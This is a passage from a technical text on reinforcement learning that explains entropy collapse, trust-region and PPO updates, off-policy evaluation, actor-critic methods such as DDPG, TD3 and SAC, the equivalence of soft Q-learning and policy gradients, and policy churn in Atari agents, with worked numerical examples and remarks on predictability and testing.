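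*Entropy*, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \pi(a|s)$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0.69 for a 50:50 choice and about 0.0005 for this agent. Researchers call this loss of randomness *entropy collapse* when it happens before the agent has found good behaviour. Some implementations add an entropy bonus to the objective, which rewards the policy for staying random. The bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives, but sometimes these are actions it already has good reason to avoid.

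The same problem can affect whole states. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions move the agent left and the only reward is at the right-hand end. An agent that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the reward, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. In another example, with two states, the agent learns to stay in one of them. The share of time it spends in the other falls from 20% to as little as one part in ten million, so it almost stops learning there and the average reward stays flat for a long time.

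Kakade and Langford note that any on-policy method has to wait as long on the chain. This includes Sarsa, which stores action values instead of an explicit policy, so the explicit policy isn't what makes the chain hard. An off-policy agent could learn the route from somebody else's records, if such records exist.

### Local optima

Even with perfect gradients, the agent may settle on a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy would be much better. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms that look identical to it, so it has to use the same probability $p$ of turning right in both. Turning right twice earns 2, turning left twice earns 1, and one turn each way earns nothing. The expected return is

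$$J(p) = 2p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/3$. If $p$ starts at 0.4, following the gradient leads to turning right every time, for a return of 2. If it starts at 0.3, the same procedure leads to turning left every time, for a return of 1. Someone who knew only the reward and the training method couldn't predict which way the agent would turn.

Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of policy-gradient learning with a value function converges to a local optimum for any differentiable policy. The proof requires step sizes that shrink in a particular way and a value function whose form matches the policy's. They note that Q-learning and Sarsa can fail to converge to any policy in some simple problems. The policy-gradient guarantee means that the agent's behaviour eventually stops changing, but it doesn't establish which local optimum the agent will reach or how long that will take.

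### How far should one update go?

The gradient gives a direction but no safe distance. Kakade and Langford addressed this with *conservative policy iteration*. Their method uses estimated action values to find an approximately greedy policy $\pi'$, then moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a|s)$$

They proved a lower bound on the resulting improvement. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, values are scaled to the same range, and the discount is 0.9. If the greedy policy's actions have an average advantage of 0.1 in the states the agent now visits, their formula sets $\alpha$ to 0.0025. The new policy then follows the greedy policy on average once in 400 steps, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125. Adopting the greedy policy outright could make the agent much worse, because its actions may be bad in states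 the agent rarely visits now but would visit often afterwards.

This method combines the two approaches. The program uses values to suggest new action probabilities, then takes a small step towards them by mixing them into the old ones. It can take this small step only because it keeps the old probabilities.

*Trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO) extends the idea to policies in general. It measures changes with the KL divergence:

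$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

This is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Moving a two-way choice from 50% to 52.5% gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, and moving it to 60% gives 0.020. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \geq L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

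$L$ is a prediction of the new policy's return, based on the old policy's advantages and how often the old policy visits each state. The constant $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. When the new policy is the same as the old one, the right-hand side equals the old policy's actual return, so the true return can never fall if each update maximises the right-hand side.

The guarantee assumes exact advantages and a KL penalty based on the state where the policy changes most. It is also far too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600, so even the step from 50% to 52.5% would need a predicted gain in return of about 50.

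The practical algorithm drops the penalty. It estimates the advantages from samples and maximises $L$ while keeping the *average* KL divergence over visited states below a limit $\delta$, which Schulman and colleagues set at 0.01 in their robot experiments. If the policy changes equally in every state, this limit allows the probability of one option in a two-way choice to move from 50% to about 57%. But a state that accounts for only 1% of visits has only 1% of the weight in the average, so if nothing changed elsewhere, the probability in that state could jump from 50% to over 96% in one update. Emergencies are rare, so a limit on the average gives the least protection in states where an unexpected change might do the most harm.

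Schulman and colleagues compared the average with the maximum. The two had similar effects, but the maximum was practical only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task with a six-parameter policy. On the harder tasks, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty instead of a KL limit did not learn to make them hop or walk forward.

Later work proved a weaker guarantee for the average limit. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) use $\delta$ to bound how much return one update can lose. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original bound also holds with the two policies swapped inside the KL divergence. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) warns that the guarantees behind mainstream algorithms apply only when the agent uses tables or something close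 to them, not large networks.

These guarantees are all about return, and a policy can change in ways people care about while its return stays the same or rises. The KL limit restricts behaviour more directly. If the KL divergence is at most 0.01 in every state, no action's probability can change by more than about 7 percentage points in one update. Over many updates, however, the policy can still change by any amount.

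### PPO removes an incentive

TRPO has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every update, which makes it expensive for large networks. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) replaces the constraint with a change to the objective. Let $r$ be the new probability of the recorded action divided by its old probability, and $\hat{A}$ its estimated advantage. For each sample, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

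The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The width of the clip, $\epsilon$, is usually around 0.2. If an action has a probability of 50% and an advantage of 1, the objective is as follows.

| New probability | Ratio | Objective without clipping | PPO's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 55% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
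| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Raising the probability beyond 60% doesn't change the objective for this sample, so the sample neither pushes the probability higher nor pulls it back down. Updates for other states can still push it past 60%, because all states share the network's weights. The optimiser can also overshoot, because the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient at the start of each batch. If PPO used raw returns of around 100 and plain gradient steps of 0.1, its first step would make the agent nearly certain of whichever action it drew, as in the example without a baseline. Schulman and colleagues accordingly describe clipping as removing the incentive to leave the range, and *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describe it similarly.

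Because the clip applies to a ratio, it restrains rare actions much more than common ones. If the clip is set at 1.2 times the old probability, raising an action's probability from 1% improves the objective only up to 1.2%. An action at 90% would reach its clip at 108%, so samples of that action can keep pushing its probability up to 100%. Clipping therefore doesn't prevent entropy collapse and may make recovery slower, since the probability of a good action that has become rare can rise only slightly with each batch.

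Clipping still makes a large difference to performance. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39, because training on one task ended far below the random policy. With a clip of 0.2, the average was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best KL penalty. After the first update on a hopping task, the new policy differed from the old one by a KL divergence of about 0.02, which is about the same as changing the probability of one of two options from 50% to 60%. The later section on updates discusses whether PPO keeps changes this small throughout training.

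### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* also search for a good explicit policy, but they never ask which actions led to a high return. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed them as a replacement for the usual methods. A program makes many copies of the policy, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each copy's parameters, runs each for an episode and records its total return $F_i$. It then moves the parameters towards the noise that did well:

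$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies, $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, and each $\varepsilon_i$ comes from a standard normal distribution, so copy $i$ uses the parameters $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i$. In a simplified case with one parameter, set to 2.0, the program might try 1.9 and 2.1 and get returns of 10 and 12. The estimated slope is 2 divided by 0.2, or 10, so the program raises the parameter.

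This does not require action probabilities or a differentiable policy. The policy can be deterministic, such as a network that takes the action with the highest output. Those outputs would look like action values, but they would not be predictions of anything, because training depends only on how well the agent behaves.

The drawback is that every parameter has to be adjusted using the same single number. Schulman and colleagues tested two related methods, the cross-entropy method and CMA, alongside TRPO. They found that both did poorly on the larger control problems and attributed this to the amount of data such methods need as the number of parameters grows, though they also note that these methods are hard to beat at Tetris. Limiting the noise in the parameters doesn't limit changes in behaviour the way TRPO does, because a small change to a network's weights can sometimes change its actions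 a great deal.

### What explicit probabilities allow

If a program can compute the probability of every action, engineers can compare two versions of an agent before running the new one. They can calculate the KL divergence between the two versions' action probabilities in any state they choose, including rare states that hardly affect an average. They can also penalize this divergence during training, as developers of language models do, to keep the agent close to a version they have already tested.

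Known probabilities also make it possible to estimate a new policy's return from an old policy's records. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and its simplest form weights each recorded episode by how much more or less probable the new policy makes it:

$$\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}\right) R(\tau_i)$$

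Suppose the can-collecting robot has made 1,000 one-step decisions on a low battery. It recharged 800 times, with an average return of 12, and waited 200 times, with an average return of 10. Engineers are considering a policy that takes each action half the time. They weight the recharging records by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the waiting records by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This gives an estimated average return of 11.0 for the new policy, compared with 11.6 for the old one, so they can reject the new policy without running it. If the records include damage or near misses, they can use the same weights to estimate how often those would happen under the new policy.

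As in other off-policy learning, the records must include every action the new policy might take. When episodes are long, their weights can differ so much that a few episodes determine almost the whole estimate. For example, a 50-step episode has a weight of about 9,100 if every ratio is 1.2, but about 0.00001 if every ratio is 0.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ makes the estimate less erratic but introduces some bias.

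An implicit policy can support much of this if it acts at random with known probabilities. An ε-greedy agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 takes the action it values more with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%, and its logs are as easy to reweight as those of an explicit policy with the same probabilities. Purely greedy policies are much harder to compare, because the KL divergence between two of them is infinite in any state where they disagree.

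The effect of penalising changes to a policy, however, depends on what the agent stores. Suppose an agent chooses actions using a softmax over its value estimates, and new experience shows that waiting is worth 15 when the estimate was 12. A penalty that keeps the action probabilities close to what they were would have to keep that estimate too low or raise the others to match, making the estimates less accurate. An explicit policy's preferences aren't forecasts, so engineers can limit changes to them without making any estimate less accurate.

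## What changes when an agent has both an actor and a critic?

In an actor-critic agent, the critic's forecasts guide the actor's training, so the agent doesn't have to wait for complete returns. In some methods, the critic only scores actions the agent has already taken. In others, training moves the actor towards actions with higher forecasts, whether or not the agent has tried them, so a wrong forecast can do much more damage.

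The actor-critic design is among the oldest in reinforcement learning. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two simple adaptive elements to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart. The system's only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that one element held and adjusted the policy, while the other, the adaptive critic, learned from the failure signal to evaluate control decisions from moment to moment.

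A critic of this kind can score each step with a TD error computed from state values:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a failure gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0. The critic's estimate is −0.2 when the pole is nearly upright and −0.6 when it is tilting. With a discount of 0.9, a push that takes the pole from nearly upright to tilting has a TD error of 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.2 = −0.34. The program can make that push less probable straight away, without waiting for the pole to fall.

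### Two learning speeds

The critic forecasts returns under the actor's current policy, so every change to the actor makes the forecasts slightly out of date. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) dealt with this by updating the actor more slowly than the critic. In a fuller paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, they require the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's to shrink towards zero. Step sizes of $1/k$ for the actor and $1/k^{0.6}$ for the critic at update $k$ would satisfy this condition. After a million updates, the actor's steps would be about 250 times smaller than the critic's, so the critic would be evaluating a policy that hardly changes.

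Under this condition and some others, they proved that the gradient of the actor's performance keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero if the critic learns without bootstrapping. If the critic bootstraps, the gradient is only guaranteed to come within some distance of zero, and less bootstrapping makes that distance smaller. The proof covers critics that are weighted sums of fixed kinds of features, not deep networks.

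Konda and Tsitsiklis also showed that the critic doesn't need to learn the whole value function, because the actor's update uses only part of it. When a softmax actor chooses between two actions in one state, the only information from the critic that affects its average update is the difference between the two actions' values. A critic that overestimates both values by 10 therefore gives the same average update as a perfect one.

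*Actor-critic Or Critic-actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) reverses the usual speeds, so that the actor learns faster than the critic. The usual fast critic and slow actor approximate *policy iteration*, a classical method that evaluates a policy fully before improving it. A fast actor and slow critic approximate *value iteration*, which updates values as if the agent will always take the best action, much as Q-learning does. The paper proves that the reversed version converges when it uses lookup tables, and in the paper's experiments this version performed about as well as the usual one. Its actor nearly keeps up with the best action under the critic's current values, so its explicit policy is almost the same as the implicit policy that the critic alone would define.

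### Scoring the actions the agent has taken

In A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO, the critic estimates the advantage of actions that the agent drew from its own policy. A2C updates the actor as REINFORCE does, but uses an estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ in place of the return.

The simplest estimate of an action's advantage is the TD error. In the can-collecting example, the robot's policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one, and we assume its critic has the correct state values, 13.8 for high and 12.4 for low. If the robot waits on a high battery, it gets one can and the battery stays high, so the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 13.8 − 13.8 = −0.38, which is the advantage of waiting. If it searches, the TD error is +0.62 when the battery stays high and −0.62 when it runs low. These average to 0, which is the advantage of searching because the policy always searches on a high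 battery. A single TD error can be misleading, but the average equals the advantage as long as the critic's state values are correct.

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues presented in 2016, adds later TD errors with decreasing weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the sum reduces to the single TD error. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus the baseline $V(s_t)$, as in REINFORCE with a baseline. Engineers choose $\lambda$ to balance bias from the critic's errors against variance in the returns.

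Suppose the robot waits on a high battery and then searches, and the batch of data ends there. The true advantage of waiting is −0.38, but the search happens to go well and doesn't drain the battery. The last column of the table shows the effect of a separate problem, an error of 1 in the critic's value for the state the robot reaches after its first action.

| $\lambda$ | Estimated advantage of waiting | Shift from an error of 1 in the next state's value |
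|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.38 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | +0.15 | 0.045 |
| 1 | +0.18 | 0 |

At the two higher settings, luck changes the sign of the estimate, and the update makes waiting more probable. Averaging over many episodes removes this error, but the error in the last column lasts until the critic improves. Some dependence on the critic is still often worthwhile. Barto, Sutton and Watkins cite Sutton's surprising 1988 result that a few real rewards plus a value estimate often predict the expected return better than the actual return does.

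A2C and PPO need fresh data, so they can't use a replay buffer, as DQN does, to break up runs of similar steps. The lecture notes *Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C)* describe how A2C and its asynchronous predecessor A3C instead run many copies of the environment in parallel. In A3C, each worker copies the current actor and critic, collects its own experience and sends its gradients back to a shared network.

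Sigaud's *Being Actor-Critic* uses "actor-critic" more narrowly than Silver's scheme does, following Sutton and Barto in reserving the term for methods whose critic learns by bootstrapping. That excludes REINFORCE with a learned baseline, even though it trains both a policy and a value function. The distinction matters for risk because a baseline can be badly wrong without changing the average update, whereas errors in a bootstrapped estimate bias the actor's updates.

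The critic in A2C and PPO outputs one value per state rather than one per action, even with bootstrapping. It can overrate the state an action leads to, but that error can affect the actor only after the agent takes the action and reaches the state. The rewards that follow give the critic evidence against the error.

### Moving the actor up the critic's slope

DDPG, TD3 and SAC use a critic that takes both a state and an action and forecasts the return, $Q(s,a)$. If the actions are continuous, the program can compute how the forecast would change if the action were slightly different, and adjust the actor accordingly. For an actor that outputs a single action $\pi_\theta(s)$, the *deterministic policy gradient* is

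$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\right]$$

where $D$ is the replay buffer. The second factor is the slope of the critic's forecast at the actor's current action. The first is the way that action depends on the actor's parameters. If the actor outputs a torque of 2 and the forecast rises with more torque, the update changes the parameters so as to raise the torque.

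This update contains no reward or action probability and needs only states from the buffer, so rewards affect the actor only through the critic. Sigaud regards separating the critic's data from the actor's as the crucial step towards off-policy learning. DDPG combines this update with DQN's replay buffer and target networks, and explores by adding random noise to the actor's output.

SAC does much the same with a random actor. Its objective adds an entropy bonus at every step:

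$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_{t+1} + \tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. The actor's own update maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, \varepsilon}\left[Q(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a|s)\right], \qquad a = f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)$$

The function $f_\theta$ turns random noise $\varepsilon$ into an action, for instance by multiplying the noise by a learned spread and adding a learned mean. The program can then backpropagate the critic's gradient through the sampled action to the mean and the spread.

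Both kinds of actor share a weakness with the maximum in Q-learning, which tends to pick out overestimated actions. Suppose a task consists of a single action $a$, and the true return is $10 - (a-1)^2$, so the best action is 1. The agent's data cover actions up to 2, and there the critic is exactly right. Beyond 2 it has no data, and its forecast happens to be $12 - 3(a-3)^2$, which has a false peak at 3. An update to some other state has pushed the actor's output to 2.1. With a step size of 0.1, following the critic's slope gives this:

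| Update | Action | Critic's forecast | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.10 | 9.57 | 8.79 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 11.61 | 7.31 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 11.94 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 11.99 | 6.23 |

The critic's forecast rises at every update while the true return falls, so anyone who monitored training through the critic would think the actor was steadily improving. The actor ends near 3, where the forecast is 12 and the true return is 6. In a longer task, the forecast of 12 would also enter the critic's targets for earlier states.

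If the actor had started at 1.9, it would have followed the slope to 1 instead. An implicit policy that compared the forecasts for all actions would choose 3 whatever the starting point. The problem therefore comes from maximising over forecasts for actions the agent hasn't tried, with or without a separate actor. An actor that follows local slopes can sometimes miss a false peak that a thorough search would find.

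A2C would behave differently at 2.1. If it drew 2.6, it would get a real return of 7.44, which is below its baseline of about 8.8, so the update would make 2.6 less probable and move the policy back towards 1.

Like Q-learning, DDPG can correct its forecast by trying the overrated action, unless it is learning offline. But it has to make the mistake first, which on a physical robot could damage something.

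Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe a related feedback loop in which unintended changes in the critic alter the gradients used to update the actor, and changes in the actor alter the critic's targets.

### TD3's two critics

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) in 2018 to counter overestimation in actor-critic methods. It trains two critics from different starting weights and uses the lower of their forecasts in the target for both:

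$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i'\big(s',\, \pi'(s') + \varepsilon\big)$$

The primes on $Q$ and $\pi$ mark slowly changing target copies, and $\varepsilon$ is a small random change to the action. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two updates of the critics, which is a mild version of the slow actor in Konda and Tsitsiklis's theory.

If one critic forecasts 12 at the false peak and the other forecasts 7, the target uses 7. Using the lower forecast helps only where the two forecasts differ. Both critics learn from the same buffer and usually have the same architecture, so they may make the same error about actions missing from the data. If their forecasts are 12 and 11.5, the target still uses 11.5 for an action that is worth 6.

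The actor follows the gradient of the first critic alone. The second critic makes the first one's targets more conservative, but it doesn't stop the actor from moving toward actions whose value the first critic already overestimates. SAC in its usual form also uses the minimum of the two critics in the actor's update, which protects against this error more directly.

The random change to the action flattens narrow peaks, because the target then also depends on neighbouring actions. It has little effect on broad ones. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would lower the average forecast around the peak by only about 0.12.

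Taking the minimum also introduces the opposite error, underestimation. If both critics are right on average with independent standard normal errors, the lower forecast is too low by 0.56 on average. Underestimation is usually less dangerous than overestimation, because training moves the actor away from underrated actions and toward overrated ones. It can still keep the agent from taking a good action that the critics disagree about. If the best response to an emergency is uncommon, the forecasts for it may be among the least certain.

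### When Q-learning and policy gradients are the same

Adding an entropy bonus to the return brings the value-based and policy-based approaches much closer together. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, show that the best policy is then a softmax over the optimal action values, which with a plain entropy bonus means

$$\log \pi(a|s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}, \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

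With action values of 1.0 and 0.9 and a temperature of 0.1, the two actions have probabilities of 73% and 27%. The state value is about 1.03, which is higher than either action value because it includes the bonus for randomness.

Schulman and colleagues went further and compared the updates. Take a single decision with reward $r$, and let a network's value estimates be $q(a)$. *Soft Q-learning* moves $q(a)$ towards the observed reward and draws actions from the softmax above. Rearranging that formula gives $q(a) = v + \tau \log \pi(a)$, so the gradient of the squared error is

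$$\nabla \tfrac12 \big(q(a) - r\big)^2 = \big(q(a) - r\big)\big(\tau \nabla \log \pi(a) + \nabla v\big)$$

The part with $\nabla \log \pi$, averaged over actions drawn from $\pi$, is a policy-gradient update with an entropy bonus. The part with $\nabla v$ trains a state value to predict the reward plus that bonus. The two parts are an actor update and a critic update like those in A2C.

A single Q-learning step therefore changes both the policy and the implied state value. Suppose the agent in the example takes the first action and receives a reward of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate of that action's value rises from 1.0 to 1.1. This raises the probability of the action from 73% to 88% and the implied state value from 1.03 to 1.11.

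The equivalence also holds for tasks with many steps. Schulman and colleagues built a Q-learning method that uses no target network or ε-greedy exploration, and its learning dynamics closely matched those of A3C on Atari games. The versions with an entropy term performed as well as the standard ones or slightly better.

The result depends on conditions that ordinary Q-learning doesn't meet. The return must include the entropy bonus, or a KL penalty in the more general version. The agent must draw its actions from the softmax over its current values, at the same temperature that appears in the objective, which rules out data from an old replay buffer. The equality is between average gradients, and it fixes the relative weight of the policy and value terms. The result also treats one set of parameters as both a value function and a policy. When the actor and critic are separate networks, they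 can disagree, as in the earlier example, where the actor's output was 2.1 but the forecast was highest at 3.

*A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) makes the more modest claim that policy gradients and soft Q-learning give the same result in expectation when trained to optimality. In its derivation, soft Q-learning becomes standard Q-learning as the temperature goes to zero.

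Nachum and colleagues also connected the two approaches in 2017, in a paper on bridging the gap between them. If each action has only one possible outcome, the optimal policy and state values satisfy

$$V(s_t) = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - \tau \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

for every action, including bad ones. A program can therefore train a policy and a value function to satisfy this equation on anyone's records. The match between soft Q-learning and policy-gradient updates needs on-policy data, but this relation between their solutions doesn't.

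The equivalence is strong evidence that whether a policy is implicit or explicit needn't matter by itself. Under the equivalence's conditions, an agent that stores action values and one that stores action probabilities and a state value change their behaviour in the same way on average. If DQN and A2C behave differently in practice, the reasons may be DQN's greedy choices, its use of old data or its learning target.

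The stored information isn't quite the same, though. Adding 5 to both action values in the example leaves the probabilities at 73% and 27% but raises the state value by 5. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) likewise notes that a policy gradient alone can't determine a constant that raises all the action values equally. If the policy is optimal and its temperature is known, a tester can work back from 73% and 27% to an action gap of 0.1. But the tester can't tell from the policy whether the agent expects a return of 100 or −100, so they can't tell whether it is choosing between two good outcomes or two disasters.

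### Is actor-critic a third family?

Silver's scheme treats actor-critic methods as a separate family, and Konda and Tsitsiklis also distinguish them from actor-only and critic-only methods. Konda and Tsitsiklis argue that actor-only methods estimate each gradient afresh, without accumulating information from earlier episodes, while critic-only methods may learn good values but offer no reliable guarantee about the resulting policy. Actor-critic methods are meant to address both weaknesses.

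In his course slides, Sigaud rejects the three-way division and sorts methods into those that start from a critic and those that start from the policy gradient. He classes A2C, DDPG, TD3 and SAC with DQN as value-based, and PPO with REINFORCE and TRPO as policy-based.

| Method | What changes the actor | Data | Sigaud's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Scores of sampled actions | On-policy | Value-based |
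| PPO | Scores of sampled actions, with clipping | On-policy, nearly | Policy-based |
| DDPG, TD3 | The critic's slope | Off-policy | Value-based |
| SAC | The critic's slope and an entropy bonus | Off-policy | Value-based |

His grouping works well for DDPG, TD3 and SAC because their actors stand in for the maximum in Q-learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* notes that even sampling an action from soft Q-learning's implicit policy is difficult and needs an approximate procedure. SAC trains an actor network to do this sampling.

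The placement of A2C is harder to defend because, like PPO, it draws actions from an explicit policy, scores them with a learned state value and follows a policy gradient. Sigaud himself says that A2C blurs the classification. The equivalence result gives some reason to connect A2C with Q-learning, but only in the setting where their updates are the same.

For safety, how the critic affects the actor matters more than the label "actor-critic". From the label alone, an engineer can't know whether an agent's policy can move toward an action that the critic overrates and the agent has never tried. This can happen in DDPG, but in A2C the agent would have to try the action first.

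### What runs after training

After training, engineers usually discard the critic and run the actor alone. If the actor sampled its actions during training, they often remove that randomness too. SAC, for example, samples actions during training, but engineers commonly use the mean action afterwards. Tests then need to cover the deterministic version, because it may visit different states from the random one.

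Discarding the critic makes the agent's behavior harder to correct. Suppose engineers find the false peak in the earlier example and repair the critic so that its forecasts are right everywhere. A greedy agent using those forecasts would switch to action 1 at once. An actor at 2.94 stays there until further training moves it, and with a step size of 0.1 it needs 14 updates to come within 0.1 of the right action. If training has already ended, repairing the critic has no effect on the actor's choice of action.

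Because of the same separation, later changes in value estimates can't alter a deployed actor's behaviour. A value-based agent's behaviour is just as stable if engineers freeze its estimates.

Some systems keep using the critic after training, by sampling several actions from the actor and carrying out the one the critic rates highest. The policy is then partly implicit again, so testing the actor alone no longer covers the agent's behaviour. Sampling more actions makes it more likely that the critic overestimates the value of one of them, so an error in the critic that had no effect on the actor during training can still determine what the agent does.

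## How much does behaviour change from one training update to the next?

In a typical value-based agent, a single training update can change the preferred action in nearly a tenth of states. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured these changes in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) and called them *policy churn* because most may be unnecessary. Churn makes an agent less predictable, since a test of its behaviour may be out of date one update later.

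To measure it, they work out how much probability moves between actions in a state:

$$W(\pi,\pi'|s) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)|$$

The policy change is measured in each state, then averaged over states from the agent's experience. If an agent's probabilities for two actions go from 52.5% and 47.5% to 49.75% and 50.25%, the policy change in that state is 0.0275. If a greedy agent switches actions, the change is 1. For greedy policies, the average is therefore the fraction of states where a different action now has the highest value.

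### Two agents on 15 Atari games

Schaul and colleagues tested DoubleDQN, which is DQN with double Q-learning, and R2D2, a larger agent whose network keeps a memory of earlier frames. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. A DoubleDQN update uses 32 transitions from a buffer of a million, so nearly all the affected states were outside the batch. R2D2 uses batches 80 times larger, a different optimiser and a different way of sampling old experience, so churn does not seem to require DoubleDQN's version of any of these.

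Measurements show that the greedy action changes in 10% of states after about one update. Over 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, guessed how many updates this would take. Their median guess was 1,000, and the guesses ranged from one to a million.

DoubleDQN makes about ten million updates in a full training run. If each update changes the greedy action in 10% of states, the greedy action in an average state changes a million times over the run. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changes its label for an average image only about ten times during training, although the two kinds of training differ in many ways.

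Most of the million changes must undo earlier ones. Schaul and colleagues compared versions of R2D2 many updates apart. As the number of updates between versions grew, the share of states with a different greedy action rose quickly and then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. If every state were equally likely to switch to any of R2D2's 18 actions, a rate of 6% per update would leave about 94% of states with a different action after 100 updates. Churn therefore seems to change the greedy action repeatedly in some states and not in others.

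Behaviour also keeps changing after the agent has stopped improving. On Pong, where DoubleDQN's play was arguably optimal by the end, about 5% of greedy actions still changed at each update. Someone watching only the score would have thought that the agent's behaviour had stopped changing.

### What causes churn?

To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the training at a time. They also ran separate experiments on the set of actions and the action gap.

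| Change to training | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| All new data come from a frozen policy | Still high |
| Frozen policy, and real returns replace bootstrapped targets | Still high |
| Only the network's last layer keeps learning | Drops dramatically |
| The agent gets all 18 Atari actions, including redundant ones | Little change |
| A different learning rule widens the action gaps | Drops substantially |

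The result for frozen data rules out the explanation that the agent's changing behaviour changes its data and so causes further churn. Churn also stayed high when the targets were real returns, so bootstrapping isn't the main cause either. When Schaul and colleagues gave an agent three copies of every action, its switches weren't concentrated among copies of the same action, so churn isn't just swapping between actions that do the same thing.

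Of the changes made after the 50 million frames, only training just the last layer had a large effect on churn. This turns the network into a weighted sum of fixed features. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn most likely needs both a deep network, in which every update can affect every state, and noisy updates. An explicit policy can also be trained with a deep network and noisy updates.

The action gap is more closely related to how value-based agents choose. The can-collecting robot's gap of a quarter of a can is so small that an update about another state could easily change what it does when its battery is low. Advantage Learning widened the gaps by artificially lowering the values of the worse actions. This makes the greedy choice harder to change, but the gap no longer measures the return the agent expects to lose by choosing the other action.

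### Exploration without random actions

A value-based agent can keep exploring even when engineers set ε to zero so that it always takes the highest-valued action. In many of the Atari games, DoubleDQN learned well with ε at zero after an initial period of random exploration. Its greedy policy changed so often that the agent still tried a wide range of behaviour.

Schaul and colleagues confirmed this by letting the agent act with its target network, which changes only once every 7,500 updates. Performance fell in some games with ε at its usual 0.01, and collapsed in most of them when ε was also set to zero. R2D2 relied more on ε, and setting it to zero appeared to harm exploration in half the games.

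Exploration through churn is probably less haphazard than ε-greedy exploration, because churn tends to switch the agent between actions with similar estimated values. An agent that has learned that an action is deadly is unlikely to take it through churn, but will sometimes take it under ε-greedy exploration. Churn can still lead the agent to take a dangerous action if it underestimates the danger. Setting ε to zero during training removes the deliberate randomness, but churn can still change the agent's behaviour.

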